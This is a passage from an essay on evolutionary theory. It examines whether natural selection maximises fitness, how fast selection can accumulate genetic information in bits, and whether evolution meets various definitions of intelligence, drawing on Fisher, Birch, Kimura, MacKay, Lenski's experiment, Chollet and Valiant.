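Fisher's theorem still holds here, but it covers only the change in mean fitness that selection would cause if each type's fitness stayed fixed. When half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors a fitness of 3, so the mean is 2.25. In the next generation only a third cooperate. With fixed fitness values, this shift would have raised the mean by 0.25, which equals the variance of 0.5625 divided by 2.25, as the theorem requires. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.61, so mean fitness falls to 1.89.

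Grafen argues that the partial change is a natural way to isolate what selection does, and that critics who reject it haven't offered another. Birch replies that selection often causes the rest of the change too. He is clearly right about the prisoner's dilemma. The model has no mutation, bad weather or luck, so the environment gets worse only because selection makes defectors more common. Fisher was entitled to classify that loss as environmental, but the classification isn't evidence that selection improves populations.

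Similar games occur in nature. Trees in a forest put much of their growth into trunks, mostly to avoid being shaded by other trees. If they all stayed short, they would collect about as much sunlight with far less wood. Cooperation does evolve in many species, but it needs conditions that favour it, such as kinship or repeated meetings between partners.

Some populations never settle into a stable mix of types. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types that compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Each type becomes common in turn and then loses ground to the type that beats it. If such a population returns exactly to an earlier mix, any quantity that depends only on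 the mix also returns to its earlier value, so it can't have risen at every step. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, thinks it implausible that anything close to fitness is being maximised when the fitness of a type depends on how common it is.

### Luck and leftovers

The calculation of 96 generations also ignores chance. It begins with the variant at 1 per cent, but a new mutation begins as a single copy. If each carrier leaves 1.1 offspring on average, with random variation around that figure, the variant dies out about 82 per cent of the time, even though few real mutations have an advantage as large as 10 per cent. Biologists call such random changes in frequency genetic drift. In small populations, drift can also spread harmful variants. Among fifty wolves, an allele that lowers fitness by a tenth of one per cent has nearly the same chance of taking over as one that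 has no effect on fitness.

Inheritance limits selection in another way, because each new design has to grow out of an old one. The standard example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side of a mammal's body, it travels down the neck past the voice box, loops under the main artery near the heart, and climbs back up. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in a fish takes a short route behind one of the arteries that serve the gills. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and their hearts moved further from their heads, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small increase in length did little harm, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have meant rebuilding the embryo. Kurzweil complains that evolution cannot start a design again, and on this point the evidence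 supports him.

An ecologist can answer that selection finds the best of the available options, and that a direct nerve was never available. That may well be true, but if the modeller can remove an option whenever the animal doesn't choose it, no observation could count against the claim that animals do the best they can.

### Gould and Lewontin against adaptationism

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made this suspicion famous in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), which accused British and American biologists of forty years of "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". They objected to the method of adaptationists, who, in their account, divide an organism into separate traits and invent a story about what each is for. If a trait looks less than perfect, adaptationists explain it as a compromise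 between competing demands.

The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up a dome. Any round dome set on four arches leaves these gaps, and in St Mark's in Venice artists filled them with mosaics that fit so neatly that the triangles look as if they were designed for them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of organisms are similarly by-products of how a body develops or of what its ancestors were like. The title also refers to Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's foolish optimist, who claimed that we have noses in order to wear spectacles.

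The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists should still begin by looking for a function. He argued that nobody can show directly that a trait arose by chance, so a biologist should accept chance only after the adaptive explanations have failed. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the architectural example. He wrote that the builders could have filled those corners in other ways and chose a shape that suited mosaics, so the spandrels were designed after all. Dennett makes a fair point about the building in Venice, but it doesn't support an adaptive explanation that nobody has tested. Gould denied having attacked natural selection itself. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he describes the target as the view that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms.

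Few biologists would defend that view today, and many would say they never did. Gould and Lewontin were right that a plausible story is easy to invent. But their examples could not settle how many traits are by-products, which biologists can only find out by testing traits one at a time. A good optimality model helps because it predicts a specific number, such as how many eggs a bird will lay, before anyone counts them.

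### Four claims in place of one

Much of the dispute comes from people using "maximises fitness" to mean different things. Birch separates four claims. Two concern the mean fitness of a population, and two concern whether each individual has the fittest form or behaviour available to it. In each pair, one claim is about the direction in which selection moves a population, and the other is about the population's equilibrium.

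| Claim | Conditions that support it | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pushes mean fitness up | One gene, random mating, fixed fitness values, differences in survival only | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Populations come to rest where mean fitness is highest | The same | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Populations come to rest where each individual does the best it can | A steady environment, plenty of time, and genes that can produce the best form | Sickle-cell anaemia |
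| Selection pushes populations towards that point | Small improvements that add up | Rock-paper-scissors lizards |

Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argues that none of the four entails any of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a population of defectors has the lowest mean fitness that the game allows, yet each defector is doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator among them would get 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's choice is the best reply to everyone else's.

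Selection can maximise a population's mean fitness while leaving most of its members without the fittest combination of alleles, as sickle-cell anaemia shows. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against it, people with no copies have none, and people with two copies have a serious blood disease. If these groups had fitnesses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively (invented figures), selection would bring the allele to one in nine copies of the gene and hold it there. Mean fitness would then be 0.911, the highest that a randomly mating population can reach with these two alleles. But only about 20 per cent of people would have the best combination, while 79 per cent would have no protection from malaria and just over 1 per cent would have the blood disease.

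Starting everyone with the best combination wouldn't help. If all the parents carried one copy, half of their children would too, but a quarter would have none and a quarter would have two, so mean fitness would fall from 1.0 to 0.775 in one generation. Grafen himself has drawn attention to cases like this. At the start every individual is optimal and no available alternative would spread, so his links hold, even though the population is about to change greatly. Birch concludes that Grafen's theorems are correct but don't show where populations reach equilibrium.

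The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein has suggested a way round this. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread and carry the population onwards. This is plausible, but it requires the right mutation to turn up while malaria is still a threat.

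Even the claims about mean fitness hold under narrower conditions than the table may suggest. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak, although the fitness of each combination never changes. This can happen because selection favours genes that do well in the parents, even if they do badly in the children, who inherit them in new combinations.

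Birch accepts that selection sometimes produces traits close to the best available, and he proposes to work backwards from them. If a trait is nearly optimal, conditions that allow optimisation probably held while it evolved, and biologists can look for independent evidence that they did. This approach seems right because it treats optimisation as something to establish for each trait, although it means giving up a law that covers them all.

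### What is left of Kurzweil's premise

A critic of Kurzweil can now say that evolution has no overall achievement to divide by time. Fitness was the obvious candidate, but no general law makes it rise. We also can't look at where selection has taken a population and call that the goal. By that standard, selection in the prisoner's dilemma reliably maximises the number of defectors, but a river also maximises the amount of water in the sea. Calling something an optimising process is informative only if we can say beforehand what it optimises.

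Many traits can be judged against a fixed standard. A lens has to focus light and a heart has to pump blood, and these physical requirements stay the same however many rivals already meet them. Engineers use selection in the same way when they run evolutionary algorithms. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) describes such algorithms as a tool for mathematical optimisation. The programmer chooses the measure of success, and if it stays fixed, the candidates usually improve, though they may get stuck on a local peak. A defender of Kurzweil can therefore argue that selection does optimise eyes, hearts and wings, and that he had such designs in mind.

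The human brain, the example a defender of the optimising view relies on most, is a harder case. One popular explanation of its size is that people had to outwit other people. If so, it grew for much the same reason that trees in a forest grow tall, which is to compete with their neighbours, and the competition need not have raised the population's mean fitness. A defender can accept even that, because wasteful competition can still produce a large brain.

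## How much selection evolution does, and how fast

For a trait with a fixed standard, such as an eye or a heart, one way to measure how well selection has done is to calculate how likely chance would be to do as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Geneticists had been doing similar calculations since about 1960 to find out how much selection can achieve in one generation.

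### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky's recipe is to rank every possible outcome from worst to best and find what share of them are at least as good as the one achieved. Then

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 shows 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each further bit halves that share. On the earlier landscape of eight genotypes, the climber started at 000, where six genotypes were at least as fit, which is 0.4 bits. It got stuck at 100, where only three were at least as fit, which is 1.4 bits. The climb therefore added exactly one bit. Reaching the summit would have shown three bits in total.

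Larger landscapes need sampling, which *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) did for simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. About one random network in 10¹⁶ had a fitness of 0.99 or more, so a network that good represents about 53 bits of selection. Of the roughly 10¹⁴⁵ possible networks, an astronomical number are that good, but nobody would find one by guessing. As the networks evolved in simulation, fitness rose almost steadily at first, then far more slowly near the top, where better networks are much rarer.

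The measure depends on a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them, and both are open to argument. It also leaves out effort, as commenters on Yudkowsky's essay complained. Someone who makes a billion random guesses and keeps the best gets about 30 bits. A breeder who keeps the better half of 100 animals in each generation gains one bit each time, and so reaches 30 bits after 30 generations and only 3,000 animals, because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains.

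### Why one bit per generation looks like a ceiling

Suppose that a fraction *s* of each generation's offspring survive to breed, and that a certain genotype makes up a share *x* of the offspring. Selection can do no more for this genotype than let all its carriers survive. Its share among the survivors is then *x*/*s*, so

$$x' \le \frac{x}{s}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log_2 x' - \log_2 x \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

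If half the offspring survive, a genotype can at most double its share of the population in one generation, which is a gain of one bit. If one in sixteen survives, the share can rise at most sixteenfold, which is four bits. A genotype carried by one in 1,024 individuals therefore needs at least ten generations to take over a population that loses half its offspring each generation.

Real selection falls well short of this, because many deaths are accidents and most genes make only a small difference to survival. The bacterial variant with a 10 per cent advantage took 96 generations to get from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. That is 6.6 bits, or 0.07 bits per generation.

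In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane studied the same limit by counting deaths. A review essay in Inference explains the idea with a mutant that can have at most ten successful offspring. After two generations it has at most 100 descendants, which take the places of about 100 animals without the mutation. Haldane estimated that replacing one gene throughout a species requires deaths equal to about thirty times the population, largely regardless of how strong the selection is. If a species can lose a tenth of its members this way in each generation, it can replace one gene every 300 generations.

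The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura converted these deaths into bits. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, used a quantity called the substitutional load, $L_e$, which is the amount by which replacing old genes with better ones lowers the population's fitness while it goes on. In the simplest case, as a gene spreads from a share *x* to the whole population, the loads of all the generations add up to ln(1/*x*). The information gained is log₂(1/*x*), the improbability of the same change by chance. Dividing one by the other gives the rate per generation:

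$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L_e$$

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that selection accumulates 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. He calculated this from a load of 0.199, which he derived from Haldane's rate of replacement and the hypothesis that evolution keeps the total load as small as possible. He put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at around 10⁸ bits. This total matches the rate per generation if a generation lasts about a year.

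10⁸ bits is 12.5 megabytes, which is not far from the 23 megabytes of working code that Kurzweil found in the human genome. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because Kimura's bits measure how improbable a change was, and a very improbable change may need very little storage. At one replacement every 300 generations, 0.29 bits per generation comes to 87 bits per replacement, but one letter of DNA can store only two bits.

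Haldane's rate also looked too slow to fit the evidence. It allows fewer than 700 replacements in five million years, with 25-year generations. In 1968 Kimura estimated from comparisons of proteins that mammals had replaced one letter of DNA about every two years. He kept Haldane's limit and concluded that most of these replacements had made no difference to fitness, and so had required no deaths.

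Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. If couples have *N* offspring on average, a species gains less than about log₂(*N*/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. This is the same formula as before, since two of the *N* survive in a stable population. Four offspring per couple allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Worden counts only information expressed in the body or behaviour. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if all its members eventually have blue eyes.

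He illustrates the pace with an innovation that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent, such as an organ for sensing electric fields. Chance will almost never produce all 40 bits together, so he supposes ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At the start of a step, one animal in sixteen has the right version by luck, and that version takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten steps therefore take about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

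Worden applies the ceiling to the human brain, which grew rapidly over about two million years. At one bit per 25-year generation, selection could have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, to the design of the entire human body in that time. He infers that we share about 99 per cent of our brain design with other primates, and that language must mostly reuse older machinery. His argument depends on whether the ceiling holds for animals that reproduce sexually.

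### What sex changes

The British physicist David MacKay published a very different answer in 1999. As Worden describes MacKay's model, each genome has *G* sites, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* bits with recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction.

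The square root comes from the spread of a bell curve. Suppose each genome has 10,000 sites, and each site starts with a 50 per cent chance of being good. Genomes then have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the better half survive, they average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 5,040 good sites. The average chance that a site is good has risen only from 50 to 50.4 per cent, so there is nearly as much variation as before. If breeding then mixes the survivors' genomes thoroughly, the next generation again forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of almost 50, and selection can add another 40 good sites.

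Without sex to mix genes, the gains would soon stop. *Information Geometry 16*, by the mathematician John Baez, gives a version of Fisher's theorem in which a population's variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which it learns. Sex maintains that speed by continually producing new variation.

In the idealised case, with a population large enough to avoid losing good versions by accident, the rule gives these figures:

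| Generation | Good sites | Bits, by Yudkowsky's measure | Limit if genomes are only copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,940 | 1,100 | 50 |
| 100 | 8,580 | 4,100 | 100 |
| 150 | 9,650 | 7,800 | 150 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

Only half the offspring die in each generation, yet the population gains an average of 50 bits per generation. The earlier derivation holds if a genotype can become more common only when its carriers leave copies of it. Sexual reproduction breaks that assumption because it creates new genotypes, and a child can combine good sites that no ancestor had together.

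MacKay's model answers Kurzweil's 1990 doubt that selection could improve more than a few traits at a time. In the model, selection improves thousands of sites at once, even though it acts only through which animals survive to breed. Suppose that 100 traits vary independently and count equally towards survival. Each trait then improves at a tenth of the speed it would reach if survival depended on it alone, so the total improvement across all 100 is ten times what selection on a single trait would produce. Selection is slow for each trait, as Kurzweil thought, but it can still improve many traits at once.

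His doubt is closer to the truth for organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. If two useful mutations arise in different bacteria, the descendants of one usually displace those of the other, and the lost mutation has to arise again in the surviving line.

Worden rejects MacKay's model because it makes fitness a simple sum. He argues that the enzymes in a chain of reactions all have to work, so their effects multiply, and that one wrong part can ruin an eye or a brain. The point about multiplying is weaker than he thinks. If every good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, the animals with the most good sites would still be the fittest, and the same animals would breed, because only the ranking decides who survives in MacKay's model. Worden's point about parts that have to fit together is much stronger, because a site may then be good in one genome and bad in another, and shuffling can break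 up combinations that work.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that how much selection changes a genome depends heavily on how strongly its letters interact. They use the NK model, a standard simulated landscape in which the modeller sets the strength of those interactions. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters, about the size of a bacterium's. If the letters don't interact, selection reaches the best possible genome and changes about three-quarters of the letters. If every letter's effect depends on all the others, the population stops at a local peak after about 17 helpful mutations, with only one letter in 300,000 changed.

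Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. MacKay's assumption is a reasonable approximation for traits like body size, to which many genes each add a little, and animal breeders rely on something very like it. Worden's caution seems right for a new organ with interlocking parts. He writes that he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new trait, but in his example of the electric sense, a sexual population can spread all ten steps during the same 130 generations if each step is useful independently. That is ten times as fast as his figure of 1,300 generations, which is still correct if each step is useless until the one before it is in place.

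*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a self-published critique of his 1995 paper, adds that sperm compete before fertilisation. This selection eliminates no offspring, so a limit based on the number of offspring does not account for it.

A more general bound is consistent with both results. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved that the rate at which information accumulates can't exceed the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, measured either as a load, like Kimura's, or as the variance in relative fitness. The bound holds for any form of selection, mutation or recombination. In a population of 10,000 it is 10,000 times the cost, which is high enough to allow MacKay's rate but too high to tell us how fast any real population evolves.

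### The 25-megabyte genome

The same dispute undermined an estimate by Yudkowsky. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), written a year before his essay on optimisation power, he tried to work out how much useful DNA selection could protect from copying errors. He combined the ceiling of one bit per generation for mammals with the rule of "one mutation, one death", which geneticists had used for decades. Under this rule, each harmful mutation causes one death on average, whether it is severe and kills its first carrier or mild and spreads to many animals before it kills any. Mammals miscopy about one letter of DNA in 100 million per generation, so he argued that selection can maintain at most about 100 million useful letters. At two bits a letter, that is 25 megabytes.

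Yudkowsky then wrote a program to check the result, and its output didn't match. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of DNA selection could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. At the mammalian rate, the limit would allow all three billion letters of the human genome to be useful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and withdrew his calculation, but kept the older arguments for some sort of limit.

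A summary of the debate on LessWrong, an online forum, explains the error. Each mutation may require a death to remove it, but one death can remove several mutations. Suppose that animals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors carry about 92, so selection can keep up with about eight new mutations per animal per generation. With 10,000 harmful mutations per animal, it could keep up with about 80. This is the same square root as in MacKay's result, and it depends on the same assumptions of thorough mixing and perfect selection.

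Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, had derived the inverse square by a different argument. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages out only by breeding fruit flies. Her colleague catches one released fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The longest message she can send this way sets the limit on how much information selection can put into the fly. If one site in 1,000 mutates per generation, a short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold about 700 bits. Under sexual breeding, a very long genome can hold about 115,000 bits, with selection only slightly favouring the right state at each site. The population must number more than about 250. For clones, the limit is proportional only to 1 over the mutation rate, so the advantage of sex increases as the mutation rate falls.

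According to Peck and Waxman, selection weeds out changes in at least 7 per cent of human DNA. That much DNA would take up 49 megabytes, about twice Yudkowsky's limit, but they don't accept this figure as the amount of information that selection has created. At a local peak in the NK model, every change is harmful, so selection preserves every letter, including the vast majority that were not originally selected. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about software. A programmer may make only a few deliberate corrections to otherwise random code, and nearly all of the code may still end up doing something.

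### One bit in 25 years, or in 20 minutes

All these rates are per generation, so the rate per year depends on generation length, as it did for the wolves and the microbes. At one bit per generation, a population with 25-year generations gains four bits in a century. One with 20-minute generations gains 72 bits in a day, which is about 660,000 times as fast.

In a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay on optimisation power, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be in bits per second. He also pointed out that a desk calculator running a billion times faster would then score a billion times higher, even though it would still be a desk calculator.

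Population size also differs enormously between species. Every newborn animal or cell tests a slightly different genome, and a population runs all these tests at once. A billion bacteria with 5 million letters of DNA each, and a typical bacterial error rate of one letter in 10 billion, produce about 500,000 new mutations per generation. Only 15 million one-letter changes are possible, so each turns up about once in 30 generations, or every ten hours. The 10,000 wolves of the earlier example also produce about half a million mutations per generation, since their genomes are much longer and their error rate is higher. But a wolf genome has some seven billion possible one-letter changes, so trying each once takes the wolves about 15,000 generations, or 60,000 years.

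A large population helps much less when an improvement needs two mutations at once. The billion bacteria would take tens of millions of years to produce any particular pair in the same cell division. They would take far less time if the first mutation were harmless, because cells carrying it would survive until the second occurred. A huge population therefore tests all the genotypes one mutation away but very few of those two mutations away, which is why local peaks are a problem even for bacteria.

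In Watkins's analysis, the limit for clones rises with the logarithm of the population, so increasing the population from a million cells to a billion raises the limit by only 50%.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can watch evolution happen. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, each in its own flask with a small supply of glucose. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That is six to seven generations a day, or about 2,400 a year. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so each population evolves by mutation and selection alone. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. They can later thaw the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants to see which multiply faster.

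After 2,000 generations, the descendants grew about a third faster than their ancestor when the two competed, and after 50,000 generations about 70 per cent faster. The gains became smaller over time but hadn't stopped, even though the conditions never changed.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate in bits. After 20,000 generations, a cell from one of the populations had about 45 mutations. Picking one particular change from some 14 million possible one-letter changes takes about 24 bits. If selection had picked all 45, it would have supplied about 1,100 bits, or 0.05 per generation. This is probably too high, since other mutations might have served as well. The estimate is a twentieth of the simple ceiling of one bit per generation, but it still comes to about 130 bits a year, whereas people would gain one bit in 25 years even at the full ceiling.

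The most surprising result was that, by about generation 31,500, some cells in one of the twelve populations could use citrate as food when oxygen was present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The growth medium had always contained citrate, and once the cells got better at using it, the population grew several times larger.

Lenski's student Zachary Blount then restarted that population many times from its frozen samples. Citrate use evolved again in some of the replays, but only in those started from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made it possible, and they had spread, or at least survived, in the population before any cell could feed on citrate.

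## Whether an optimiser without foresight counts as intelligent

The bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate depended on mutations from thousands of generations earlier. An engineer who fitted parts that far ahead would be credited with planning, but the bacteria evolved without any planning. Whether such a process counts as intelligent depends partly on how intelligence is defined, and people who have assessed evolution's intelligence have used different definitions.

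### Four definitions applied to evolution

Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a definition of intelligence from Kurzweil's 1999 book: "the ability to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals". Nobody uses resources optimally, so Kurzweil presumably means that a thing is more intelligent the better it uses the resources it has. Evolution's tasks would be the problems that an organism's surroundings pose, such as finding food or keeping warm. Its goal would be fitness or, since selection doesn't reliably raise fitness, a fixed standard such as a sharp image on the retina. It is harder to decide which resources to count. Evolution takes a great deal of time and an enormous number of lives, but it needs no engineers, drawings or calculations. It therefore scores low if time is the scarce resource, as Kurzweil assumes, but rather well if the scarce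 resource is thought.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind, left resources out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything observed so far. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An agent that received the full reward of 1 in one environment with a 10-bit program, and no reward in any other, would score 1/1,024.

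The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this principle as a justification for these particular weights. Some weighting is still necessary, because if every conceivable environment counted equally, no strategy would do better on average than any other.

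Legg and Hutter thought the mention of limited resources in Kurzweil's definition was either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if a rat could solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, would need unlimited computing power.

To score evolution on this measure, someone has to specify the agent and the source of its reward. A population of wolves receives no reward beyond its members' survival and reproduction, and the obvious total, mean fitness, can fall because of selection itself. Natural selection therefore has no score until somebody supplies a goal from outside. An evolutionary algorithm could have a score. It could try many strategies, keep variants of those that received the most reward, and beat chance in a wide range of environments, though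 it would do badly wherever early mistakes forfeit most of the reward. Nobody can compute its exact score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, replaced the infinite sum with a sample of randomly generated programs. They called the result an Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, and an evolutionary algorithm could have one.

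In 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation". In *Optimization*, he proposes dividing a process's optimisation power, in bits, by the resources it used. The "cross-domain" condition excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Evolution easily meets this condition, having produced both the bee and the beaver. But it fails on efficiency. Although nobody can yet build a butterfly, human engineers use vastly less time and material than evolution does, so Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards.

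Yudkowsky himself raised a difficulty in another essay, *An Alien God*, where he points out that no single Evolution directs the whole process and that there are as many evolutions as reproducing populations. A population of beavers tries out only slightly different beavers. If each population counts separately, its evolution uses few resources but is narrow. If all of life counts as one optimiser, it is very broad, but its resources include every organism that has ever lived. We can't combine the breadth of all life with the modest resources of one population.

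The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill across a chosen range of tasks, with more credit when those tasks differ from what it has already met. Leaving out some weights, his formula comes to

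$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what a system has at the start, experience is what it meets while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. For evolution, a task would be a new environment, the priors would be the population's starting genome, and the experience would be every organism born until the population is well adapted. The citrate eaters score poorly by this standard, because their population needed about 31,000 generations to use a food that was there from the start. Producing an eye or a brain would not in itself raise evolution's score, since Chollet regards skill as only the output of intelligence.

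A low score on Chollet's scale doesn't place evolution below people in general, because he ties the measure to a chosen range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the comparison he has in mind as an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, and warns that his puzzles may end up measuring an aptitude for that sort of puzzle. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a version for living things:

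$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{viability} \times \text{gain in competence}}{\text{data} + \text{energy} + \text{development} + \text{time}}$$

The four terms in the denominator lower the score, and viability reflects how well the system kept itself alive while learning. A species that died out halfway through adapting would score badly, which seems right. But the formula adds energy to years, so someone has to decide how many joules should count the same as a year, which is the same problem Kurzweil had with time.

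### The case that selection is blind

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins compared natural selection to a watchmaker with no foresight. On the earlier landscape of eight genotypes, someone who could read the whole table would step down from 000 to 010, because that path leads to the summit at 111. Selection isn't affected by where a step leads. A population might drift to 010 by accident, but it would be just as likely to do so if 111 were fatal.

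Dawkins also wrote a small program to show how much selection can do without planning. It started with 28 random characters, copied them many times with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy was closest to a line from *Hamlet*. In his first run it reached the line in 43 generations, while the chance of typing the line correctly in a single random attempt is about one in 10⁴⁰. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it compares every copy with a distant target and life has no such target. In nature, each intermediate form has to be good enough to survive as it is.

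Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculated how much the lack of foresight hinders evolution when parts depend on one another. Suppose that gene B raises fitness by 5 per cent, but only in animals that also carry gene A. A new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population. If every animal has A, a single copy of B therefore has one chance in ten. If only 1 per cent have A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and its chance drops to one in a thousand. So A usually has to become common first, then B, then perhaps an improved A that works better with B. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, including some for use with parts she hasn't yet designed.

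Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that the turns can overlap. By his formula, once half the population has A, a new copy of B already has one chance in twenty. Another commenter replied that trial and error may still be worth doing if each trial takes few enough resources. A third quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who see blindness as an advantage. Because mutations are random, they aren't restricted by an engineer's limited understanding, and selection can arrive at solutions that no engineer would have thought of. All of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's main point, because a process can produce surprising results without predicting them.

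Selection also works without a representation of its goal. A thermostat has a dial that sets the temperature it maintains, but no part of a wolf population represents "more descendants". In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines a human engineer who has built a creature that can plan and would simply tell it what it was for. Selection instead left people with separate appetites for fatty food, sex and much else, and they can satisfy the appetite for sex while using contraception.

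Dennett described natural selection as having "competence without comprehension". He often quoted a critic who complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory let someone make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic had summarised the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd. Alan Turing had similarly shown that a machine can do arithmetic correctly without knowing what a number is.

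Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" is weaker evidence against evolution's intelligence than people often assume, because he also held that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences that don't themselves comprehend anything. A brain can understand a chess position although no single neuron does, so the mindlessness of each birth and death doesn't prove that the whole process is mindless. A better reason to distinguish a population from a brain is that a person can imagine a plan and reject it without acting on it, whereas a population tests a bad design by producing animals that die of it.

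### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) argued that evolution is a weak form of learning. He applied to organisms a mathematical theory he had founded, which describes what machines can learn from examples in a reasonable time. A cell, for instance, has to produce a protein under certain conditions, and there is an ideal rule for when to do so. Mutations slightly change the rule the cell follows, and selection keeps the versions that perform better on average. A type of rule is evolvable if a population of realistic size can get close to the ideal within a realistic number of generations.

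To see which rules pass, suppose that three signals matter and that each is present half the time. The ideal rule might be to make the protein only when all three signals are present, or only when an odd number of them are. The table shows how often a partly evolved rule of each kind, which uses only some of the signals, gives the right answer. A rule that uses no signals always makes the protein.

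| Signals in the rule | Ideal: all three present | Ideal: an odd number present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

In the "all three" column every addition helps, so selection can build the rule step by step, but in the "odd number" column nothing helps until the rule is complete. With 20 possible signals there are about a million odd-number rules, and all but one of them are right exactly half the time. A student could usually work out the correct rule by algebra from about 25 examples with the right answers. Selection can't, because it acts only on an organism's overall success, not on which cases it got wrong. Valiant proved that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable, and odd-number rules show that some learnable rules are not evolvable.

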